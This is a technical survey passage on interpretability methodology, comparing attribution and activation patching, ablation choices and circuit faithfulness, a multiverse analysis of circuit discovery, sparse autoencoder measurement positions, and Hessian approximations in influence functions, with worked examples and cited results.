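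The two tests also used different standards. The first compared the estimates with patching scores, and the second compared them with circuits that people had found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. A method can match those circuits better than ACDC does without approximating patching better.

Syed and colleagues also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531 and concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The slope doesn't establish this, because two sets of scores with equal spread and a correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) would give nearly the same slope from scatter alone.

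Hanna and colleagues added a third standard, *faithfulness*. They ran GPT-2 small with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit and checked whether the behaviour remained. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully corrupted model. They compared plain attribution patching, integrated gradients with five points, and real activation patching on six tasks.

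Plain attribution patching did worst on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, because the method had given a low score to the edge from the input to the first feed-forward layer, without which little else works. Integrated gradients avoided this mistake. On a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, circuits from activation patching quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.

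Activation patching did not always produce the most faithful circuit. On a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), integrated gradients with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, and neither circuit built from actual patching scores did as well. Patching measures each edge's effect separately, and the edges with the largest effects don't necessarily make the best circuit together, so patching is the reference procedure for ranking components but not for finding a circuit.

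### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching and their second-order correction on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. For large patches, they split δ into K equal steps and correct at each one, which in theory shrinks the remaining error in proportion to 1/K<sup>2</sup>. The table shows some of their results, where "names" is the task about who receives something and "facts" is factual completion.

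| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The paper's headline figure for larger models, an error reduction of up to 82%, comes from the second row. The same model's error fell by only 8% on factual completion. One correction step more than doubled the error on Pythia 410M because the patch was so large that the higher-order terms outweighed the second-order term.

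Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases, but with ten points the estimate was still off by 32% to 64% on the three smaller models tested on facts. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the exact calculation don't measure quite the same patch.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the gradient estimate's error to how later layers respond to the patch rather than to the patched component's own function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the component's curvature produced errors above 750%. This would explain why earlier repairs limited to the component helped little.

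One of their own comparisons fits this account less well. For neurons in Pythia 410M, the median error was 35% when they patched the input to the neuron's activation function and 4% when they patched its output. Only that function lies between the two points, so the function seems to matter a lot for neurons, even if its curvature at the starting point predicts the error poorly.

To warn users about bad estimates, the paper proposes a *reliability score*:

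R = |δ<sup>T</sup>Hδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

This is the size of the first omitted term relative to the estimate. In the toy case it is 4/4 = 1, so the error could be as large as the estimate. On Pythia 410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were right.

Zhang and Wang suggest screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only the flagged ones. This saves compute only when the correction is more demanding than a single step, such as several correction steps or direct patching. The attribution patching score contains the same term as the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the score for every component can apply that correction to all of them without extra compute.

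The correction improved circuits. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects on the names task, and the corrected version found all 20. One head, L4H11, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th under activation patching but 27th under attribution patching, where its estimate was 4.4 times too small. The correction moved it to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so the reliability cut-off would have flagged it. On a task about completing a range of years, five correction steps raised the overlap with the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. The order of all heads hardly changed, so most of the benefit went to components near the selection cut-off.

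### Correcting many estimates with a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, published in October, avoid second derivatives. They observed that on a single prompt the errors of many components lean in the same direction. A small sample of exact measurements can therefore estimate the shared error, much as the last method in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison of benchmark subsets checked its predictions against questions the model had answered. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

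1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and measure a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the rest of the budget measuring the components with the largest estimates exactly.

On Gemma 2 9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than with the same running time spent only on measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 14% to 18%. Either way, nearly all of the ten most important neurons were already identified correctly, so the method helps more with estimating the sizes of effects than with finding the top-ranked neurons.

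The sample has to represent the components whose estimates it is used to correct. When the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the names task.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct that component's average effect on new prompts. It cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, which confirms that some of the error is bias, but raised it by 52% on the names task with Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers consider this failure consistent with the calibration having measured mainly components with large estimates. Anyone using this version should therefore check it on a few new prompts first.

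### Failures on particular models and tasks

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why seven language models make mistakes when closing nested parentheses in code. They needed circuits as a baseline for their own method and first tried approximations that take less compute, such as edge attribution patching. They report in an appendix that these "did not yield circuits with reasonable faithfulness scores". They then switched to direct patching, but had enough compute to patch only attention heads, so they kept every feed-forward layer in the circuit. They disclosed this restriction and the reason for it. Direct patching avoided the approximation error in the scores, but the resulting circuit can't show which feed-forward neurons matter.

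How closely attribution patching matches activation patching can vary widely between models, even when their inputs are altered in the same ways. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They made the same changes to the instructions for both models, estimated the effect of each layer with attribution patching, and checked selected layers with activation patching. The correlation between the two methods' results was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

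The worst errors on π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" changed to "right". In four layers, attribution patching estimated effects close to zero or slightly positive where activation patching measured strongly negative ones. Leaving out these instructions barely raised the correlation, to 0.097. A researcher who validated attribution patching on GR00T and then applied it to π0.5 would have had no reason to expect such poor agreement.

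### Identifying the procedure behind a ranking

The word "attribution" doesn't specify which procedure was used. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses during training, it means a component's direct contribution to the final score. In one of the library's examples, the three components with the largest attributions were in the last three layers, while the three with the largest patching effects were in the first two layers.

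The term "integrated gradients" is also ambiguous, because the method can vary one component, all components or the input itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in one sentence, which names the variant and states that it averages gradients along the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs.

For a reader to know which approximation tier produced a component ranking, a paper would need to state:

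- The procedure, including the number of points or correction steps, and whether it scored components separately or together.
- The exact place of the patch, such as before or after a neuron's activation function.
- The prompt pairs, the direction of the patch and the metric (circuits are also sensitive to the metric and to the type of ablation).
- The run in which the researchers took the gradient. Syed and colleagues used the clean run, and Wulff and Cangelosi the corrupted one.
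- The rule that turned scores into a ranking or circuit, such as whether it ignored their signs.
- The components that the researchers also patched directly, how they chose them, and how well the two sets of scores agreed.

The last item is the most informative and needs only a modest number of extra passes. A tier statement for the π0.5 result could read: "We estimated layer effects by attribution patching at the output of each attention block, using gradients from the run on the altered instruction. Activation patching on selected layers gave a correlation of 0.09, with opposite signs in four layers when directions were reversed."

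## Unreported settings in circuit and sparse autoencoder studies

Researchers can check attribution patching by patching a few components directly, because it approximates that procedure. Many other settings in interpretability have no better version to check against. For example, a researcher who removes a component has to put something in its place, and several replacements are reasonable, but none is the true value that the others approximate. Without a true value, there is no error to measure. Readers can still ask whether another reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion, but only if the paper reports which choice the researchers made.

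### What goes in place of a removed component

Researchers test a proposed circuit (the components and connections that produce a behaviour) in two ways. In a knockout test, they ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour breaks down. In a keep-only test, like the earlier faithfulness tests on GPT-2 small, they ablate everything else and check that the behaviour remains.

Both tests need something to replace the ablated activations. Three replacements are common:

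| Ablation | Replacement | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component contributed, including anything that is the same for every prompt |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a set of prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts |
| Resample | The component's activation on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts (the model gets the other prompt's information instead) |

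Activation patching is a form of resample ablation.

The value that replaces an ablated activation can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this with a tiny model compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries useful information only about each character's position. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because positions are the same for every input, but zero ablation destroys it. The circuit therefore needs the connection only under zero ablation. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and found that three automatic search methods, all based on resample ablation, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues treated the resample-ablation circuit as correct instead,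 all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation also affects what a language circuit must include. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a model should continue with "Mary". A zero-ablation circuit for this task has to include the components that identify that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that select the right name. The two ablations estimate different quantities, and neither approximates the other.

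Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the best-known circuit, which performs this names task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised scores, with a median well over 100% in one version.

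Even "mean ablation" does not fully identify a procedure, because the score rose with the number of prompts in the average. A post about the work, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that averaging over about four prompts reproduces the 87%. The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model prefers the correct name by 4 units on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone prefers it by 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while averaging the per-prompt ratios of 75% and 200% gives 137.5%.

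### Which conclusions survive a different ablation

Several recent studies repeated their main tests with a second type of ablation, and their knockout results mostly held. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* knocked out circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of whole components, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The main conclusion, that these circuits are barely specific to their tasks, held under both. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured similar damage on school mathematics problems under zero ablation (40.6 ± 6.8) and mean ablation (36.3 ± 5.9). In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component of GPT-2 small ranked first for factual recall under both types of ablation.

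Some of this agreement may be almost automatic. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two ablations in seven model families. In five of them, average activations were so close to zero that the two ablations were nearly the same intervention, and the correlation between the accuracy drops was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, which a great deal of circuit research uses, average activations are often far from zero, and the correlation was only 0.541. Some GPT-2 results still hold across ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for heads that take over when another head fails, reports a stable ranking on the names task under zero, mean, resampled and random replacements.

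Keep-only tests are more sensitive to the choice of replacement values, probably because they replace most of the model rather than a small part. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the circuit preserved 33% of the model's predictions when everything else was replaced with zeros, but 3% when it was replaced with resampled activations. The higher figure is not better evidence for the circuit, because zeroing also removes some outside components that push against the predicted word. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), under zero ablation, knocking out the proposed circuit still did the most damage on average, but in one model a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" beat the circuit in the keep-only test, 69.9 to 64.0.

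The choice of prompts that supply the replacement activations can also reverse a result. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) first averaged activations over all its sets of answer labels, and resampled from whichever prompt came next. Restricting both methods to prompts of the same kind reversed one result for SmolLM3 and lowered a keep-only score for a Qwen model from +0.49 to −0.28. A description such as "we used mean ablation" would fit both versions.

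Other settings do have a right answer, and not reporting them can hide a mistake. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited a program meant to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. The program instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output, where the model has already mixed the heads together, so it never removed an individual head. Its scores correlated at 0.057 with those from a correct version, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. A researcher using either version would naturally write "we zeroed each head," which would not reveal the mistake.

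If a circuit is a list of connections, a keep-only test should keep only those connections. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit. In their five models, keeping the extra connections raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 22 to 85 percentage points.

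The main experiment by Makou and colleagues also shows that a result that changes with the ablation can be hard to interpret. They searched for circuits that copy a sequence of words, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. Connections found in only one kind of circuit helped more on that circuit's kind of word than on other words, by 2 to 3 percentage points in most models. They attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. However, zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, where no advantage could show. Under mean ablation, the measured advantage in those models was two to four times larger than under resampling, though too uncertain to be significant. Changing the ablation therefore doesn't settle whether the advantage is real.

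### One behaviour under 15,840 combinations of settings

Most of these checks change one setting at a time, but settings can interact. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed both the ablation and the way of combining scores across prompts. The resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one, measured as the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

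In a study of circuit discovery, Mahale tried every combination of a set of defensible settings, an approach called *multiverse analysis*. The method comes from psychology, where researchers had shown that trying many analyses and reporting only one can make almost anything look statistically significant.

Mahale searched for circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small under many combinations of settings, following a plan fixed before the main run. The plan combined seven search objectives, seven types of ablation, four ways of altering the prompts, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt formats and five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Some ablations don't use altered prompts, so some combinations were duplicates, and 18,480 were distinct. One search objective crashed every time because of a library bug, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit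 met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The claim stated whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If n<sub>c</sub> of the N results give claim c, the chance that two results picked at random give different claims is

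F = 1 − Σ<sub>c</sub> n<sub>c</sub>(n<sub>c</sub> − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

F is the 73.2% disagreement rate given earlier. With nine possible claims, it can't go much above 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, made up 41.1% of the results, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, made up 28.5%. Two competent researchers could therefore publish contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in the same model, each using settings that nobody would question.

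Mahale then tested how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on some of the settings:

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 73.2% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Claim names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Claim names only the layers, and circuits have the same size | 27.1% |
| As above, but with random circuits | 38.2% |

The last two rows are the main counterevidence. Among circuits with the same number of connections, those found by the searches agree more often than random ones, so the searches do pick up something about the model. The rows also show that much of the headline disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Size is part of the full claim and also affects which layers dominate.

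The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. When both circuits in a pair were the same size, the full claim differed in 34% to 58% of pairs at sizes up to 2,000 connections and in none at 5,000 or 10,000. Circuits that large probably include parts of nearly every component, so their agreement is weak evidence of where the behaviour happens.

Makou and colleagues' results suggest a different objection, that circuits can look different and still do the same job. In their largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three repeats of the same search, yet each circuit worked almost equally well on the other repeats' test data. If that is generally true, Mahale's claims differ because a search can return any of several equivalent circuits. Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse did not succeed on the same prompts. Any two were both right or both wrong on 60%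 of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This answer is only partly convincing. A third of the results were circuits of ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, so they hardly explain the behaviour. The most accurate circuits were right on about 95%, and a low kappa for them means only that their rare failures fell on different prompts. Both findings could also be correct, because Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept the search settings fixed, while Mahale varied the settings.

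The remaining results are also unbalanced. The threshold discarded 78% of combinations that used one metric and 0.3% of those that used another, so 52% of the remaining results used the second metric, instead of the planned 25%. Mahale disclosed this imbalance before fixing the plan. Each result counts equally, even if researchers rarely use its settings. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) cites methods for weighting the combinations instead.

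Mahale calls the 73.2% a lower bound because the software lacks at least one defensible type of ablation, but extra combinations could lower the figure if they agreed with the most common claim. A replication on a second model, Pythia 160M, was planned but not yet run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

The most influential setting depends on the question. The ablation and the altered prompts together explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric explained 0.7%. The metric mattered most for the claims, and fixing the ablation removed only 3 points of disagreement. The search method can matter even more than the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

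### The token at which researchers measure a feature

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a list of thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction d and, at each token, a strength a. Researchers hope that features correspond to concepts. To test whether a feature matters, they remove it at one token by replacing the activation h with h − a·d, then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

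A feature is usually active at many tokens, so the researcher has to choose one at which to measure its effect, conventionally the token where the feature is strongest. But the autoencoder determines that strength, and nearly the same feature can peak at different tokens in two autoencoders trained on the same model. Comparing the feature's effect between the two autoencoders then also means comparing effects at different tokens.

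In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders for each of two models. Each set of six shared a starting point but differed in one training choice each, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Because of the shared start, feature number 500, for example, began as the same direction in all six. On average, two versions had the same top token for 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Chance would give 3.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Agreement was lower with a larger test text because there were more candidate tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536.

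Noël then split the variance of the measured effects into parts. One part comes from differences between features, which researchers want to measure. Another comes from the interaction between feature and version, where a feature matters more in one autoencoder than in another. Readers would likely take this interaction as real disagreement between the autoencoders. To see how much of the interaction came from the choice of token, Noël remeasured the same features at tokens where they were active in all six versions.

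| Model | Tokens | Interaction, share of variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Each version's own top tokens | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Shared tokens | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Each version's own top tokens | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Shared tokens | 2.4% | 0.767 |

The *generalizability coefficient* in the last column comes from the theory of educational and psychological testing, where it measures how well a test score would hold up with different questions or examiners. Here it estimates whether a ranking of features would hold up with a different autoencoder:

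v<sub>f</sub> / (v<sub>f</sub> + v<sub>fa</sub> + v<sub>e</sub>/n)

The variance between features is v<sub>f</sub>, the interaction variance is v<sub>fa</sub>, the remaining variance is v<sub>e</sub>, and n is the number of measurements averaged. If the three variances are 60, 10 and 30 and n is 6, the coefficient is 60/(60 + 10 + 30/6), or 0.80. Without the interaction, it would be 60/65, or 0.92. The coefficient rises whenever the interaction shrinks relative to the other parts, so Noël does not count that rise as evidence separate from the smaller interaction.

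The 0.0% means the method could not distinguish the interaction from zero. The result also covers only features active at common tokens in all six versions, which are the features least affected by the choice of token. A second rule for choosing shared tokens again gave 0.0% for Gemma 2 2B but 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, so part of the improvement in the smaller model came from the first rule.

Noël's autoencoders were trained on 12 million tokens, while Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on billions. Noël also matched similar features between pairs of six Gemma Scope autoencoders, and 30% to 48% of the matched features had the same top token. This is well above the 13.9% for the small autoencoders, which may therefore exaggerate the problem, although the difference may partly reflect the matching, which selects the features on which two autoencoders are most alike. Even among near-duplicate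 features, agreement on the top token reached only about 60%.

An earlier version of Noël's paper used each autoencoder's own top tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a feature. Noël withdrew that conclusion after using shared tokens removed most of the disagreement, and kept the old analysis in an appendix. The earlier version did not report the choice of token either, because, Noël writes, "it did not look like a choice".

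### What five papers report

Noël then checked five papers that remove single features and measure the size of the effect: Bricken and colleagues (2023), Marks and colleagues (2024), Templeton and colleagues (2024), Gao and colleagues (2024) and Cho and colleagues (2026). Noël concludes that none of them reports the position of the measurement, but Noël's own table lists "one curated token" for Templeton and colleagues. Noël found no position stated in the reviewed sections of the other four. The audit covers only what the papers report, and Noël expects that several of the researchers applied controls without describing them.

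The audit also covered whether papers adjust for the size of the intervention, since removing a strong feature disturbs the model more than removing a weak one. In the sections reviewed, four papers did not state whether they made this adjustment, and the entry for Gao and colleagues is "different axis". The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared a trained autoencoder's rarest features with features from an untrained one. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones before the adjustment and about 1.69 times after it, and both differences were statistically significant.

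Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, examined the same problem in image classifiers. They compared each ablation with a scrambled disturbance of equal size at the same place. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two did almost the same damage on average, so the damage mainly reflected how sensitive that place was to any disturbance. In DeiT-Small, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the scrambled disturbances did, which is evidence that those blocks carried information the model needed.

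Noël recommends reporting the position and the number of positions per feature, dividing the effect by the size of the intervention, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, and giving the range of results across training choices. Nobody has established which token is the right one to intervene on, so a tier statement can't include the procedure's distance from a reference. It can instead include the result under a second defensible choice of tokens: "We removed each feature at six tokens where it was active in all six autoencoders. The interaction between feature and autoencoder accounted for 2.4% of variance, compared with 11.9% at each autoencoder's own top tokens."

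## Influence functions with an approximate Hessian

Safety researchers also want to know how a model would have behaved if one example had been missing from its training set, because this helps them look for the data behind an unwanted behaviour. They could remove the example and train again, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. *Influence functions* use the finished model to estimate the result without retraining. Their formula contains the inverse of a matrix that is too large to compute for any modern language model, so researchers replace it with one of several approximations.

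### From retraining to a formula

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing example z changes that average slightly, so the minimum moves. The formula estimates the effect on a query q (the output under study) in two steps:

1. The parameters shift by about (1/n) H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian of the average training loss.
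2. The loss on the query changes by about ∇L(q) times that shift.

Together, these give

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z).

A positive value means that removing z would make the model worse on the query, so z helped.

The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its *eigenvalues* are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and z has a gradient of 1 in both. Multiplying by H<sup>−1</sup> divides each gradient by its curvature, which gives shifts proportional to 0.1 and 10. The parameters therefore move 100 times as far in the low-curvature direction as in the high-curvature one.

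The estimand is the change in the query's loss after removing a training example and retraining, averaged over the randomness of training. The reference procedure is to train many models with the example and many without it. The influence function formula is generally accurate for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. Koh and Liang applied it to deep networks in 2017.

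### What each tier leaves out

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, separate the approximations between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. With retraining at the top and plain gradient similarity at the bottom, the list runs as follows:

1. Retraining, repeated with many random seeds, drops nothing.
2. The formula with the exact Hessian drops the retraining. It assumes that training reached a minimum, that H has an inverse and that removing an example has a small, proportional effect.
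3. The *Gauss–Newton* matrix drops the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters, and keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The dropped part vanishes if the model fits every training example almost perfectly.
4. The block-diagonal version drops interactions between layers, so software can invert the matrix one layer at a time.
5. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10<sup>12</sup> entries and the small matrices have two million between them. The small matrices supply the directions, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from the data.
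6. K-FAC drops that measurement and multiplies the small matrices' eigenvalues instead.
7. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian altogether and scores z by ∇L(q)<sup>T</sup>∇L(z), so every direction counts equally.

Two other methods, TRAK and TrackStar, compress the gradients by random projection and correct for curvature in the compressed space. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places them between EK-FAC and gradient similarity.

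Many implementations also add a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue, which makes the matrix invertible. With λ = 1, curvatures of 10 and 0.1 become 11 and 1.1, so the flat direction moves 10 times as far as the steep one instead of 100 times. With a very large λ, the directions count almost equally, as they do in gradient similarity. The name "EK-FAC" therefore doesn't identify the procedure unless the paper also gives λ.

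### Iterative solvers and early stopping

An iterative solver such as LiSSA keeps the interactions that EK-FAC drops, but never writes out the full matrix. Software can multiply a huge curvature matrix by a vector without storing the matrix, and repeated multiplication gives the inverse:

A<sup>−1</sup>v = α [v + (I − αA)v + (I − αA)<sup>2</sup>v + …]

Here A is the damped matrix, v is a gradient and α is a step size small enough for the series to converge. The full series is exact, but stopping early introduces error, mostly in directions with low curvature. With α = 1, ten terms recover 99.9% of the inverse in a direction with curvature 0.5, but only about 10% in a direction with curvature 0.01. Reaching 99% there takes about 460 terms.

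Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive this truncation error and write that LiSSA typically needs hundreds to thousands of multiplications. Each multiplication usually uses a small random batch of data, which adds sampling error. Zhu and Cangelosi also conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller for large models, but their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are correct and only its eigenvalues are wrong. Hong and colleagues measured the eigenvectors and found that they matched the true ones less well in deeper networks. A newer method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC and refines it with an iterative solver. According to Kreer and colleagues, this corrects some of EK-FAC's structural error but takes hundreds of extra steps per query.

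### Which approximation does the damage

Hong and colleagues tested the steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. Their networks were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian and to retrain thousands of times. They judged each method as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training images.
2. Train 50 networks on each subset with different random seeds, and average each query's loss over the 50.
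3. Predict the effect of each subset by adding up the influence scores of its images.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across the 100 subsets, and average it over the queries.

The result is called the *linear datamodelling score*, or LDS. Each setting required 5,000 trained networks. The researchers also measured the error in the approximate inverse Hessian directly. They multiplied a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would return the original gradient if the inverse were exact.

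Matrices closer to the exact Hessian generally gave better attributions. The exact Hessian did best or tied with Gauss–Newton, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table covers the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. Each cell gives a step's share of the total matrix error, then its share of the total drop in LDS, both in per cent.

| Network | To Gauss–Newton | To block-diagonal | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
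|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1 layer, 16 units | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1 layer, 32 units | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1 layer, 64 units | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
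| 1 layer, 128 units | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

The last step, which replaces measured eigenvalues with products, contributed the largest share of the matrix error in six of the eight settings. K-FAC makes this error because it assumes the size of a layer's input is unrelated to the size of the gradient at its output. Suppose the squared input and the squared gradient are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the other half. Each averages 1, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 1 × 1 = 1, but the average of their product is 2, which EK-FAC measures directly. The influence formula divides by the curvature, so these errors matter most in flat directions. Doubling a curvature of 0.1 cuts the shift from 10 to 5, while doubling a curvature of 10 only cuts it from 0.1 to 0.05.

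The paper's abstract says the eigenvalue mismatch accounts for "the majority of the error and influence loss". The table supports this for the matrix error in five settings, but not for the lost attribution quality, where the step's share never exceeds 46% and is the largest in only two settings. The block-diagonal step cost the most quality in three. After 10 epochs, the Gauss–Newton step caused 4% of the matrix error and 72% of the lost quality, so a developer who used matrix error to decide what to improve would have worked on the wrong step. (The paper's text describes the 72% as percentage points of LDS, but the figures in each setting add up to 100, so they are shares.)

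These shares don't show the total loss of quality, and the methods' scores moved closer together as training neared convergence. The networks were also tiny and unlike transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Even the "exact" Hessian depended on a cut-off, because the researchers discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value, and they did not test other cut-offs. They also did not test iterative solvers or gradient similarity.

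### When the exact Hessian disagrees with retraining

Better matrices weren't certain to help, because the formula itself only approximates retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula with an exact Hessian on a tiny network that classified flowers from a few measurements. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. The Hessian had no inverse without weight decay, so they added damping. On larger image classifiers they used an approximate solver, and results varied widely. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one.

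Later papers attributed part of the apparent fragility to how it was tested. Basu and colleagues' "retraining" was also an approximation, since it continued from the trained parameters for a fraction of the original steps instead of starting again. They compared this with retraining from scratch on a small scale and got similar correlations. They also used very few test points, and for the larger classifiers only the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and the procedures used to validate influence functions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). Hong and colleagues summarise that paper as attributing part of the apparent fragility to evaluation design and claiming that regularisation such as weight decay is not enough to fix the rest.

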